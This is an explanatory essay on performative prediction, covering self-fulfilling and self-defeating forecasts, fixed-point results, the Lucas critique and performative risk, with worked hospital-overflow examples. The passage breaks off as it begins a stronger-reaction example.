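# Why language models and trend extrapolation struggle to account for their own influence on what they forecast

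## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

Most forecasting methods assume that the outcome will be the same whether or not anybody hears the forecast. That assumption is safe for tides and eclipses but much less safe for bank failures, traffic jams and epidemics, because people who hear the forecast may act on it, and their actions can raise or lower the chance that it comes true. A *performative forecast* is one that causally affects the outcome it is about. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, trace the adjective to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance carries out an act, as "I apologize" does.

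In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that invalidated it. He concluded that theory and statistics alone could not make such forecasting work. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) retells his argument and adds that it had little influence on statistics or machine learning. Until recently, theory in both fields assumed that a model's predictions don't change the process that generates the data. Computer scientists did not develop their own formal treatment of this feedback until 2020.

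### From publication to outcome

A forecast changes its own outcome in several steps. Someone publishes it, an audience hears it and believes it enough that some people act differently than they otherwise would have, and their actions change the outcome. If any step fails, the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

When rain is forecast, millions of people hear the forecast, most of them trust it, and many take an umbrella, but umbrellas have no effect on clouds. Merton (1948) made the same point in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* using Halley's comet, since predictions of its return do not alter its orbit. Forecasts about nature can still affect some outcomes. A virus, for example, spreads through human contact, which people can reduce when they are frightened. Even the rain forecast becomes performative if the outcome is the number of commuters who get wet. The forecast and the outcome therefore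 have to be considered together.

The chain can also break much earlier. In *Performative Power in Science*, the philosopher van Basshuysen observes that if he predicted a bank's collapse tomorrow, his prediction would have very little effect, since few people would hear of it and fewer would believe it. The same prediction from an influential economic think tank, backed by prominent economists and widely covered in the news, might cause a run on the bank. He calls this difference performative power, and he takes it to depend on how many people a prediction reaches, who they are, whether they accept it, and how relevant it is to them. The same forecast can therefore change an outcome a lot, a little or not at all.

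It is hard to keep a forecast from people who might act on it. The philosopher Karl Popper observed, as van Basshuysen reports, that even if a researcher locks a prediction in a drawer, someone else can work out the same prediction and publish it. A forecast can also affect the outcome when only a few people see it. In an example that Kehrenberg and colleagues take from earlier work, some American school districts use a model to predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate, then spend extra resources on those pupils. Only a few administrators see these predictions, and they want the gloomy ones to turn out wrong.

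### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

Publishing a forecast can make the outcome it predicts more likely or less likely. A *self-fulfilling forecast* makes it more likely. Merton, who coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy", illustrated it with an invented example. In 1932, a false rumour spreads that the Last National Bank is insolvent. Depositors line up to withdraw their money, the lines alarm other depositors, and the bank fails within two days. In Merton's telling, it would have survived for years without the rumour.

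*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) breaks a bank run down into steps. One depositor believes that the bank is insolvent and withdraws. The withdrawal makes a second depositor more likely to believe it, so the second withdraws too. Both withdrawals then influence a third depositor, and the whole series of withdrawals causes the bank to fail. This positive feedback explains how a small rumour can do large damage, since people act on the belief and others who see them act become more likely to share it.

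The term has a narrower meaning in this literature than the one given above. Merton required the initial belief to be false. Biggs allows it to be "false or arbitrary", because it is sometimes hard to identify any true state of affairs before people start acting. He also requires that at least some of those involved get cause and effect the wrong way round, thinking their belief merely reflected the facts. The broader definition requires only that publication raised the probability of the predicted outcome. If a published warning raises a shaky bank's risk of failure from 30% to 60%, the warning was self-fulfilling in the broad sense, even if the bank survives.

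A *self-defeating forecast* is one whose publication makes the forecast outcome less likely. Merton mentioned this type only in a footnote, under the name "suicidal prophecy". A good example occurred in Los Angeles in July 2011, when contractors closed ten miles of Interstate 405 for a weekend to demolish half of a bridge. About 300,000 travellers use that stretch on an ordinary summer weekend day. Officials predicted terrible jams, the mayor promised "an absolute nightmare", and news outlets were soon widely using the name Carmageddon. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. downshifts and takes it easy* (2011), many people stayed at home and the first day passed without gridlock.

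*Carmageddon in Los Angeles* (Taylor and Wachs, 2014) compared traffic during the closure with traffic on ordinary weekends. Traffic on the 405 north and south of the closed section fell by more than half. A road leading to a closure would lose traffic anyway, but most of the likely detours were also quieter than usual, and the Saturday reductions reached more than 50 miles from the closure. Most drivers had cancelled their trips rather than moving them to other days or switching to public transport. A bus route parallel to the closed section lost over a fifth of its riders.

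The forecast came with direct appeals to stay away, which also contributed to the response. Taylor and Wachs think the response was so large partly because weekend trips are easy to give up and the disruption was short. On a working day, many people might have believed the forecast and driven anyway. The effect also wore off. During the first weekend, people who learned that the roads were clear began to drive again. When the other half of the bridge was demolished a little over a year later, officials made fewer predictions of chaos, the press paid less attention, and travellers gave up far fewer trips. Travellers may have learned to distrust the warnings, but the warnings were also milder and people knew from experience that they could get around, so we cannot tell from the second closure how much of the change was due to lost trust.

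### Telling the effect apart from ordinary error

When a forecast of jams is followed by empty roads, the forecast may have been performative, meaning that publishing it changed the outcome. But the engineers may instead have overestimated the number of cars, or an unrelated event, such as a sudden fuel shortage, may have reduced traffic after they made the forecast. In either of those cases, the roads would have been empty even if the forecast had been kept secret. The test for a performative forecast is whether the outcome would have been different if the forecaster had published nothing, or something else, with all other things equal.

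Biggs uses the same kind of question to separate a self-fulfilling belief from one that tracks reality, asking whether the outcome would change if the belief did. If a pupil does well, as the teacher expected, but would have done so under a teacher with low expectations too, the expectation was only an accurate reading of talent. Machine learning has a corresponding distinction between kinds of *distribution shift*, which is any change between the data used to build a model and the data it is later used on. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that such shifts have many causes, and performative prediction concerns only those caused by the use of the model itself.

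In practice, nobody can observe the same weekend both with and without a forecast. Biggs describes how doctors get around this problem when studying pain relief. They give a painkiller openly to one group of patients and secretly, through a drip that is already running, to another. Both groups get the drug but only one knows it, so the difference in relief comes from knowing. Public forecasts seldom allow such a clean comparison. In Los Angeles, the closure, the appeals and the forecast all came at once, so nobody could compare that weekend with one in which officials closed the road without warning people about the traffic.

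A forecast can prove correct because it influenced the outcome. If a bank fails because someone predicted its failure, the prediction is still recorded as a success. Merton complained that the prophet then cites the course of events as proof of having been right all along. Anyone who checks forecasts only against outcomes will mistake some self-fulfilling forecasts for skill and some self-defeating ones for blunders.

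### A hospital forecast

A small example with numbers makes these ideas easier to handle. A wave of infections is coming, and a health office publishes *p*, the probability that hospitals will overflow. People stay home in proportion to *p*. Fewer contacts mean fewer patients, so that once the office has published *p*, the true probability of overflow becomes

r(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p.

The function *r*, called the *response curve*, gives the true probability of the event for each forecast the office might publish. The 0.9 is the risk if everyone carries on as normal, which in this example is what people do if the office publishes a zero or publishes nothing. Real people might instead take a published zero as permission to hold parties. The 0.6 is the strength of the reaction, so each increase of ten percentage points in the forecast lowers the risk by six points.

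| Published forecast *p* | True probability *r(p)* after publication |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 |

This curve slopes downward, which makes the forecast self-defeating. For Merton's bank, it would slope upward because a higher published risk of failure leads to more withdrawals. For rain, it would be flat because the forecast doesn't affect the weather.

The hospital example uses invented figures and a straight line for simplicity, but such situations do occur. Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues argue that models of the Covid-19 pandemic should be judged on how they influence the course of an epidemic as well as on how accurately they predict it. A model may influence an epidemic through governments, which issue orders in response to forecasts, or directly through the public. During the pandemic, some people began to keep their distance before official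 orders took effect. The hospital example includes only the direct influence on the public.

Suppose the office has good records of earlier waves, from years when it published no forecasts, and hospitals overflowed in nine out of ten of those waves. An *extrapolative predictor* is any method that projects patterns in past data forward, from a fitted line to a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next). Applied to these records, a sensible one gives a 0.9 probability of overflow. The office publishes 0.9, people stay home, and the risk drops to 0.36. The records and the arithmetic are correct, but the records include no wave in which people had read a forecast of 0.9 beforehand. A predictor may therefore be very accurate on questions that its answers do not affect and still be badly wrong on this one.

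*Calibration* is the usual standard for probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and so on for every probability. If the office publishes 0.9 before each of a hundred such waves, hospitals will overflow in about 36 of them, and by this standard the office badly exaggerates the danger. If it used the same data and method to reach the same 0.9 each time but showed it to no one, hospitals would overflow in about 90, and its calibration would be excellent.

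### Three demands on a forecaster

Saying that the office failed to "account for its own influence" is imprecise, because the phrase covers three different abilities, and a forecaster can have one without the others.

The office has to know that other people will see its forecast. Even in ordinary circumstances it may not know this, as when an analyst works out a figure for an internal memo and a newspaper prints it. An office that thinks its forecast will stay private has no reason to depart from 0.9.

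The forecasting office also has to know how its audience will react. If it knows only that people will read the forecast, it can tell that 0.9 may be off, but not in which direction. Frightened people might stay home, or they might crowd into emergency rooms to get checked, in which case a higher forecast would raise the risk of overflow. Reactions can also change after they have been measured. Anyone who had estimated the response of Los Angeles drivers from the first closure would have expected much emptier roads during the second than there were.

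Once the office knows the curve, it still has to find a forecast that remains correct after people react to it. Suppose it knows that publishing 0.9 brings the risk down to 0.36. It might publish 0.36 instead. But people find 0.36 less alarming, so more of them go out, and the true probability becomes 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.36, or about 0.68. The corrected forecast is wrong too, and Morgenstern thought that every further correction would fail in the same way. The office needs a *fixed point*, a value of *p* for which r(p) = p, and whether one exists is a mathematical question.

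*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, a 2025 machine-learning paper, proves that accurate predictions of social events can always be found efficiently, however the predictions influence the data, but argues that such predictions are often undesirable. In the health office's table, for example, publishing a forecast of 0.9 lowers the risk of overflow to 0.36. The forecast will be wrong, but the office may well prefer the lower risk to being right.

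## When a public forecast can still come true

Morgenstern thought that correcting a public forecast would never succeed, and he illustrated why with Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty can work this out and catch him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out too, which gives Holmes a reason to go to Dover after all, and so on without end. A forecaster who tries to allow for the public's reaction seems to face the same regress.

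The regress shows that someone who corrects a forecast one step at a time may never finish, but it doesn't rule out that a correct forecast exists. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can come true even though it changes what happens. In the same year, Herbert Simon asked the same question about election forecasts, which can win votes for the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) or the predicted loser (an underdog effect). They concluded that a correct public prediction exists as long as the outcome depends continuously on the prediction, meaning that a small change in the prediction never makes the outcome jump.

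### Why a continuous response curve has a correct forecast

A public forecast is correct where the response curve meets the line r(p) = p, because there the true probability equals the published one. The curve starts on or above this line, since the true probability cannot be below 0 when the forecaster publishes 0. It ends on or below the line, since the true probability cannot be above 1 when the forecaster publishes 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must therefore meet the line somewhere.

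Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a pencil exercise. A reader draws a square and its rising diagonal, then marks one point on the left edge and another on the right. The reader cannot join the two points without leaving the square, lifting the pencil or touching the diagonal. When a forecast covers several quantities, such as prices in several markets, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology that both 1954 articles used.

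In the hospital example, r(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p, so the correct forecast has to satisfy

p = 0.9 − 0.6p,

which gives 1.6p = 0.9 and p = 0.5625. If the office publishes 56.25%, enough people stay home to bring the risk down from 90% to exactly 56.25%. It could do this before a hundred waves, and hospitals would overflow in about 56 of them. Correcting one step at a time also leads towards this number, since the successive forecasts 0.9, 0.36, 0.68, 0.49 and 0.61 miss it by less each time. No other forecast is correct here. As *p* rises, *r(p)* falls, so the two can be equal only once, and the same holds for any continuous curve that slopes downward throughout.

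Simon's proof assumes a continuous curve, but votes come in whole numbers, so vote shares move in tiny jumps. This matters little in practice, because some forecast still comes within about one jump of being correct. For example, a health office that published only whole percentages would announce 56%, and the true probability would be 56.4%.

The forecaster also has to know the curve, which is a more serious problem. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains that Grunberg and Modigliani modelled the market for a commodity, where a price forecast changes the price that suppliers expect, and so the price itself. To find the correct forecast, the forecaster needs every equation in that model, including the one for how far suppliers will believe the forecast. Suppose the public trusts the health office less than the office thinks, and the reaction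 is half as strong, making the curve 0.9 − 0.3p. The correct forecast is now about 0.69. If the office publishes 0.5625 anyway, the true probability is about 0.73.

Grunberg and Modigliani nevertheless concluded that the main difficulties in predicting social events are those of private prediction. Palacio-Vera finds this conclusion too general. His model has two types of people. "Hermits", such as drivers avoiding a jam, do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, while "trackers", such as depositors in a bank run, do what they expect most others to do. Both types revise their expectations when these turn out wrong.

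If hermits make up a significant share of the group, a correct public prediction is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe it. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast fully, a correct public prediction is possible even when a correct private one isn't, because trackers do what they expect others to do and base that expectation on the forecast. The forecaster's main problem is then being believed. These results come from a model that Palacio-Vera did not test against real forecasts.

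Economists also asked whether the 1954 result carries over to a whole economy. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, used a model of exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that most self-defeating predictions have a correct alternative, at least conceptually. Even if he was right, a forecaster who publishes needs a way to find that alternative.

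### When the reaction jumps

The crossing argument fails if the curve can jump over the line. Suppose a government orders a lockdown whenever the published probability of a major outbreak exceeds 0.5. The lockdown always prevents the outbreak, which is otherwise certain. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses a case like this to show that a correct forecast need not exist. If the office publishes 0.5 or less, there is no lockdown and the true probability is 1. If it publishes more than 0.5, the true probability is 0. No single probability of an outbreak is therefore correct, though the office can still correctly state what will happen with and without a lockdown.

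Real governments seldom follow such a sharp rule. If the chance of a lockdown rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 0.45 to certainty at 0.55, the curve is continuous again and 0.5 is correct. But the office has very little room for error. If it publishes 0.52, the true probability is 0.3, so even slightly wrong information about the government would make its forecast badly wrong.

Elections can produce a similar jump. The philosopher Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, objected to Simon's result on these grounds. Some of a candidate's supporters may want to show support without wanting the candidate to win, and they change their vote as soon as a forecast puts the candidate ahead. Suppose a candidate would get 54% if the forecast were 50% or lower, but would lose eight points and get 46% if the forecast were any higher. No forecast would then be correct.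 If the candidate lost only three points, a forecast of 51% would be correct, because the candidate would still win. Scriven thought jumps at 50% were highly plausible, since that is where the predicted winner changes.

A jump in the other direction causes a different problem, because more than one forecast can come true. If depositors panic when the published forecast of a bank's failure is 0.5 or higher, the bank's probability of failure might be 0.9 at or above that threshold and 0.1 below it, so forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would both be accurate.

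| Published forecast *p* | True probability of an outbreak | True probability of bank failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

For the bank, both 0.1 and 0.9 are correct forecasts. If a forecaster publishes 0.1 in a hundred such cases, about ten of the banks fail. If the forecaster publishes 0.9 instead, about ninety fail, or roughly eighty more. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated either way, and so has to choose between the forecasts on grounds other than accuracy, such as which outcome is better for the depositors.

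The direction of the jump explains the difference between the two examples. To get from above the line to below it without touching it, a curve has to jump down. An upward jump can't do this, so it never removes the last correct forecast, though it can add another. Sudden reactions can therefore leave the forecaster with no correct option when they make a forecast self-defeating, and with more than one when they make it self-fulfilling.

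### Choosing the forecast at random

Even in the lockdown case, the office can do better by randomising. Suppose it tosses a coin and publishes 0.49 for heads and 0.51 for tails, and the government reacts only to the published number. After heads there is no lockdown and the outbreak happens, while after tails the lockdown prevents it. The average forecast is 0.5, and outbreaks follow half the forecasts.

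This works because the office can vary the odds of the coin smoothly. As tails becomes more likely, the overall rate of outbreaks falls from 1 to 0 without a jump, so the crossing argument also applies to the average forecast and the average outcome.

This success is limited. An outbreak followed every forecast of 0.49 and none of the forecasts of 0.51, so the forecasts pass only if the check treats the two numbers as practically the same. The method also relies on the government taking each number at face value. Once officials learn that a coin decides between the two, they have good reason to ignore the difference, and if they do, the response curve changes.

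### Calibrated forecasts for any response curve

The computer scientist Juan Carlos Perdomo proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster who randomises can also efficiently find calibrated forecasts for any response curve, including one with jumps, without knowing the curve in advance. Earlier guarantees of this kind generally required the outcome to change smoothly with the forecast, which ruled out common situations such as a school that gives extra attention to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff.

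The result depends on what calibration means. Write *x* for what the forecaster knows about a case, such as a patient's age, *p* for the forecast, and *y* for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster passes a test *c* if the average of

c(x, p) × (y − p)

is close to zero, where the outcomes are those that occur after people have reacted to the forecasts. The function *c* decides how much each case counts. If it is always 1, the test only compares the average forecast with the average outcome, which is the standard that Perdomo attributes to the 1954 articles. If *c* is 1 for patients over sixty and 0 for everyone else, the averages have to match among patients over sixty. Other tests give weight to forecasts near a certain value, such as 70%, which brings the standard closer to calibration in the ordinary sense. A forecaster who passes a whole collection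 of such tests is *multicalibrated*.

To find such forecasts, Perdomo treats forecasting as a repeated game. In each round the forecaster announces a probability, and an opponent who has seen it chooses the outcome. Computer scientists already had algorithms whose errors stay small on average even when the opponent picks every outcome to make the forecaster look bad. A public that reacts to forecasts is no harder to forecast than this opponent, so the same algorithms work. The forecaster runs one of them on *n* real cases, publishing each forecast and recording what happens. This produces *n* prediction rules, and the forecaster picks one at random for each later case. For a fixed set of tests, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many cases cut it to about a tenth.

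One of these algorithms keeps a tally of past errors, giving more weight to those from similar cases and similar forecasts. It then searches for a forecast at which errors in the two directions cancel out. In the lockdown example, it would find that forecasts up to 0.5 were too low and forecasts above 0.5 were too high, so it would settle near 0.5 and publish numbers on both sides of it, much like the office with its coin.

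This answers Morgenstern for recurring events, but by a weaker standard of success than his. The tests in the lockdown example have to vary smoothly with the forecast, so they can't separate 0.49 from 0.51. The forecaster also needs many cases in which people react the same way, and Los Angeles drivers had already changed their reaction by the second closure. A hospital that scores thousands of patients may have enough such cases, but an economist who publishes a single forecast of next year's recession does not.

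Even where the method works, its forecasts may not be useful. Perdomo's example is an event whose true probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 0.5 and one point below any forecast over 0.5, so no single forecast is correct. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it still passes every test that varies smoothly with the forecast. The event then happens about half the time, and the forecasts don't help anyone predict when it will happen.

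The comparison changes if we measure accuracy by squared error, the average of (y − p)². The random forecasts are calibrated, but their squared error is about 0.25. If the forecaster always publishes 0, the event happens only 1% of the time and the squared error is 0.01. Always publishing 1 gives the same error, since the event then happens 99% of the time. The random forecasts' error is about twenty-five times as large, and no fixed forecast does noticeably worse than the random ones.

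The difference arises because a forecast of 0 or 1 makes the event much easier to predict. Calibration compares forecasts with the outcomes that followed, so it does not measure the better results that a different forecast would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model *performatively stable* if no alternative would do better on the data that the model's own use produces. They call it *performatively optimal* if no alternative would do better when each model is judged on the data its own use would produce. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the resulting data never give a reason to change the model.

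Perdomo built his example to prove that a calibrated forecast can be this poor, so it doesn't show how often that happens in practice. Squared error alone also can't settle which forecast is better. Forecasts of 0 and 1 have the same error here, but 0 nearly always prevents the event and 1 nearly always brings it about, a difference that matters far more than the score if the event is a bank failure.

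### Predicting someone who wants to prove the forecast wrong

Drivers and depositors usually react to forecasts for their own convenience or safety. Someone might instead react purely to make the forecast wrong, as Holmes must if he wants to escape. Scriven called such a person *contrapredictive*. Announcing a prediction to them ruins it. The usual reply was that the predictor could keep the prediction secret, but Scriven argued that this would not always help.

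Suppose a woman is about to turn left or right, and she knows what information a predictor has about her. She also has the time and ability to work out everything that follows from it. If the information correctly implied that she would turn left, she could work out that prediction and turn right, making it false. The information must therefore imply either a false prediction or none. Scriven distinguished secret predictions, which "are still predictions", from "unmakable ones", which are not.

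She could also toss a coin, giving the predictor an even chance of guessing correctly. Scriven argued that she can often do better by copying the predictor's reasoning. He allowed that a predictor might succeed if she was mistaken about what the predictor knew. He also thought that her choice could be fully explained afterwards, even if nobody could have predicted it.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven's proof relies on a hidden assumption. To predict what the woman will do, the predictor has to work out her calculations, and she has to work out the predictor's. How much calculation each needs depends on how much the other can do, and Scriven had assumed that both could finish. Lewis and Richardson called this assumption the Compatibility Premise and saw no reason to accept it.

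Suppose the woman has to choose after a million steps of calculation. A predictor who can carry out many more steps can follow her reasoning to the end and see what she chooses. She can't copy the predictor's calculation, because it takes more steps than she has. If she were the one with more steps, the predictor would run out first and have to guess. So for any given person there could be a predictor powerful enough to predict her, even though for each predictor there could also be someone able to escape it. Scriven needed a single person whom no possible predictor could predict.

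The argument still fails if the woman has unlimited time, because the predictor could then have unlimited time too. Neither would ever finish unless the Compatibility Premise is true after all. Lewis and Richardson did not accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

Their objection refutes Scriven's general claim, but it only helps a predictor who keeps the prediction hidden. Once the forecaster announces the prediction, the woman has nothing left to calculate, and even a very simple machine can make the prediction false. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, considers a device designed to act against any revealed prediction of its behaviour. One such device would be a lamp that switches on when someone types "off" and off when someone types "on". Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the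 position and momentum of every particle and could therefore predict everything in a deterministic universe. That intelligence would know what the lamp was going to do after each message. It could write a correct prediction on paper and lock it away, but it couldn't type a correct prediction into the lamp.

Forecasting a probability gives the forecaster more options, though Scriven thought it would not help. If the predictor expects someone to choose from a certain group of options *r*% of the time, he noted, that person can choose from it (100 − r)% of the time instead. But this response changes continuously with the forecast, and a forecast of 50% matches the behaviour it produces. To make every possible forecast wrong, the person's behaviour has to jump, for example by always choosing from the group after a forecast of 50% or less and never after a higher one. The lockdown example has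 this same response curve.

Scriven also argued that a single voter determined to prove the forecast wrong could spoil Simon's exact election forecasts, given enough money to repeat the pollster's survey and learn how voters react. One vote can make an exact count wrong, but it hardly changes a percentage. In a large group, the total response can be nearly continuous even if each person reacts suddenly, as long as people react at different forecast levels. If some people stay home once the forecast reaches 20%, others at 30% and others at 60%, hospital risk falls in many small steps as the forecast rises, and some forecast will be very close to correct. If a government can prevent the outcome by itself and acts at one fixed threshold, no such forecast exists.

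## What trend extrapolation leaves out

The health office could publish 56.25% and be right, yet a model fitted to its records gives 90%. Neither a better model nor records of more waves from the same years would change this, because none of those waves had a published forecast. The office needs to know how often hospitals overflow after it publishes a forecast.

### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

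With *x* again standing for what the forecaster knows, such as the number of early cases, and *Y* = 1 for an overflow, extrapolation estimates

P(Y = 1 | x, past forecasting practice),

which is how often hospitals overflowed under similar conditions while forecasters published whatever they published at the time, possibly nothing. An office that is about to publish *p* needs

P(Y = 1 | x, do(publish p)).

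The "do" is standard notation in the study of cause and effect, and means that someone sets the forecast to *p*, whatever it would otherwise have been. For given conditions, this second probability is the response curve r(p). In the hospital example, the first probability is 0.9, and the second is 0.36 if the office publishes 0.9.

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) uses similar notation for software that helps people make decisions. Here do(D = 0) means that nobody uses the software, and do(D = 1) means that people do. The effect of introducing the software is the difference between the two cases.

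Past records often come from years when people heard forecasts. Suppose an earlier health office published a forecast of 0.3 before half of the waves, chosen without regard to their severity, and nothing before the others. Hospitals overflowed in 72% of the first group and 90% of the second, so the records as a whole show 81%. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that whenever predictions affect outcomes, the relation between conditions and outcomes in a dataset is an average over the predictions people were seeing during data collection. The 81% estimate therefore includes the effects of the old forecasts, and it stays accurate as long as the office keeps to its old practice and doesn't publish the new estimate.

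The error in extrapolation depends on how strongly people react and how far the new forecast is from the old ones. If the reaction is linear, the error is the product of the two. In the hospital example, publishing nothing has the same effect as publishing 0, so the forecast moves by 0.9 and the error is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, the gap between 0.9 and 0.36. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove a general version for linear reactions. The error disappears only if people don't react or the new forecasts match the old ones.

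The error can go in either direction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two medical examples. When a model scores a discharged patient as likely to return to hospital soon, the patient gets follow-up care that may prevent it. When a model scores a patient as likely to die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment. Records from before the hospital used either model would therefore overstate high-scoring patients' risk of readmission and understate their risk of death.

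### The Lucas critique

Economists had encountered the same problem with the statistical models governments used to compare policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that relationships fitted to data collected under one policy will change when the policy changes, because people adapt to the new one. This argument is now known as the Lucas critique.

His best-known example concerns the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In a simple version of his model, sellers see the price of their own good before they know what has happened to prices in general. When their price goes up, they can't tell how much of the rise is general inflation and how much is extra demand for what they sell, so they produce somewhat more. Output therefore rises above normal when inflation is higher than sellers expected:

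output above normal = k × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose *k* is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for years, so sellers expect 2%. Output is then 1% above normal in a year with 4% inflation and 0.5% below normal in a year with 1% inflation. An economist who plots these years will correctly find that each extra point of inflation comes with an extra half point of output. If the government then decides to run inflation at 4% permanently, the fitted relation predicts that output will stay 1% above normal. But sellers come to expect 4%, the gap between actual and expected inflation falls to zero, and output returns to normal.

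Lucas argued that any change of policy will change an economic model, because the model consists of people's best rules for making decisions, and those rules change whenever the pattern of events that people care about changes. A health office that begins to publish forecasts changes policy in this sense, because people now have a forecast when they decide whether to go out.

Lucas's critique applies even to models that forecast well. He accepted that the big economic models of his day made good short-term forecasts, which forecasters kept accurate by constantly adjusting the models. If an equation had predicted too much for several periods in a row, they lowered its constant term by the average error. Lucas suspected that some of the drift they were correcting came from people adapting to new circumstances. Such corrections come after a change has happened, which is often good enough for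 predicting the next quarter. He thought his conclusion only occasionally mattered for short-term forecasts, but it did matter for predicting the effects of a policy nobody had tried.

Lucas thought economists might be able to estimate how behaviour varies with a government's rule if the government announces the rule, sticks to it and makes sure that people understand it. He saw no hope of this with a series of unexplained one-off decisions, because people have to guess what the government is doing and economists have to guess what people are guessing. A forecaster who publishes on a fixed schedule by a known method is like a government that follows an announced rule, so it may be possible to estimate how people react to the forecasts.

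The critique shows that fitted relationships can shift, but not by how much. Keynesian economists later tested the effects of policy changes and questioned whether the critique explained why inflation and unemployment both rose in the 1970s.

### Performative risk

Machine learning got its own version of the problem in 2020, when Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt published the paper that founded the field of performative prediction. In ordinary machine learning, a developer chooses a model's parameters, written *θ*, to make the average error as small as possible on data from a fixed source. Perdomo and his co-authors let the source depend on the model. They write *D(θ)* for the distribution of data that results from using the model with parameters *θ*, and define its *performative risk* as

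PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ).

Here *Z* is a case, such as a loan applicant and whether they repaid; *ℓ* measures the model's error on that case; and *E* is the average. The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the cases used to test them.

This notation gives exact versions of performative stability and optimality, the two standards introduced earlier. A stable model has the smallest error on the data that its own use produces:

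θ_PS minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ_PS).

An optimal model has the smallest performative risk of all:

θ_PO minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ).

For the health office, the model is a single number *p*, and the data it produces are overflows that happen with probability r(p). With squared error as the measure, the performative risk is

PR(p) = r(p)(1 − r(p)) + (r(p) − p)².

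The second term is the gap between the forecast and the true probability, and the stable forecast makes it zero. The first term measures how uncertain the event is, so it is largest when the true probability is 50% and shrinks as the event becomes nearly certain or impossible. An office that cares only about low error can therefore do better by publishing a slightly wrong number, if the reaction to that number makes the event more predictable.

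The paper's own example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. For example, such a coin could land heads 70% of the time without a prediction, and one percentage point more often for every five points by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. The table compares three forecasts for the hospitals and for this coin.

| Case | Forecast | Published | True probability after publication | Average squared error |
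|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Extrapolated | 90% | 36% | 0.522 |
| Hospital | Stable | 56.25% | 56.25% | 0.246 |
| Hospital | Optimal | 54.5% | 57.3% | 0.245 |
| Coin | Extrapolated | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Coin | Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Coin | Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

In both cases the optimal forecast is miscalibrated, and it scores better because it pushes the true probability away from 50%. In the hospital case, the office publishes a number that is slightly too reassuring, so more people go out and overflow becomes more likely. This improves the office's score only a little, and it harms patients. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of reducing error *steering*, as opposed to *learning*, which means fitting the current data better.

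Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal models are close together when people react weakly and the error measure is well behaved. Stability is much easier to confirm than optimality. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a developer can confirm it by fitting a new model to the data that the current one produces and checking whether the two models differ. To confirm that a model is optimal, the developer would have to know what data every other model would have produced.

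### Retraining on the results

When a deployed model starts making errors, developers usually refit it on recent data. Suppose the health office does this after each round, using only the data from that round, and that each round includes enough waves to measure the true frequency. Each forecast then equals the response to the previous one, p_next = r(p).

| Round | Published forecast | Resulting frequency of overflow | Distance of forecast from 0.5625 |
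|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.360 | 0.338 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.684 | 0.203 |
| 3 | 0.684 | 0.490 | 0.122 |
| 4 | 0.490 | 0.606 | 0.073 |
| 5 | 0.606 | 0.536 | 0.044 |

The forecasts alternate between above and below 0.5625, and each is 0.6 times as far from it as the one before. By the tenth round, the forecast is within half a percentage point of the correct value. In this example, the office can get this close by repeatedly fitting the latest data, without knowing the response curve or even suspecting that people are reacting.

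It isn't always enough. Suppose the public reacts twice as strongly, so that the curve is

r(p) = 1.1 − 1.2p,

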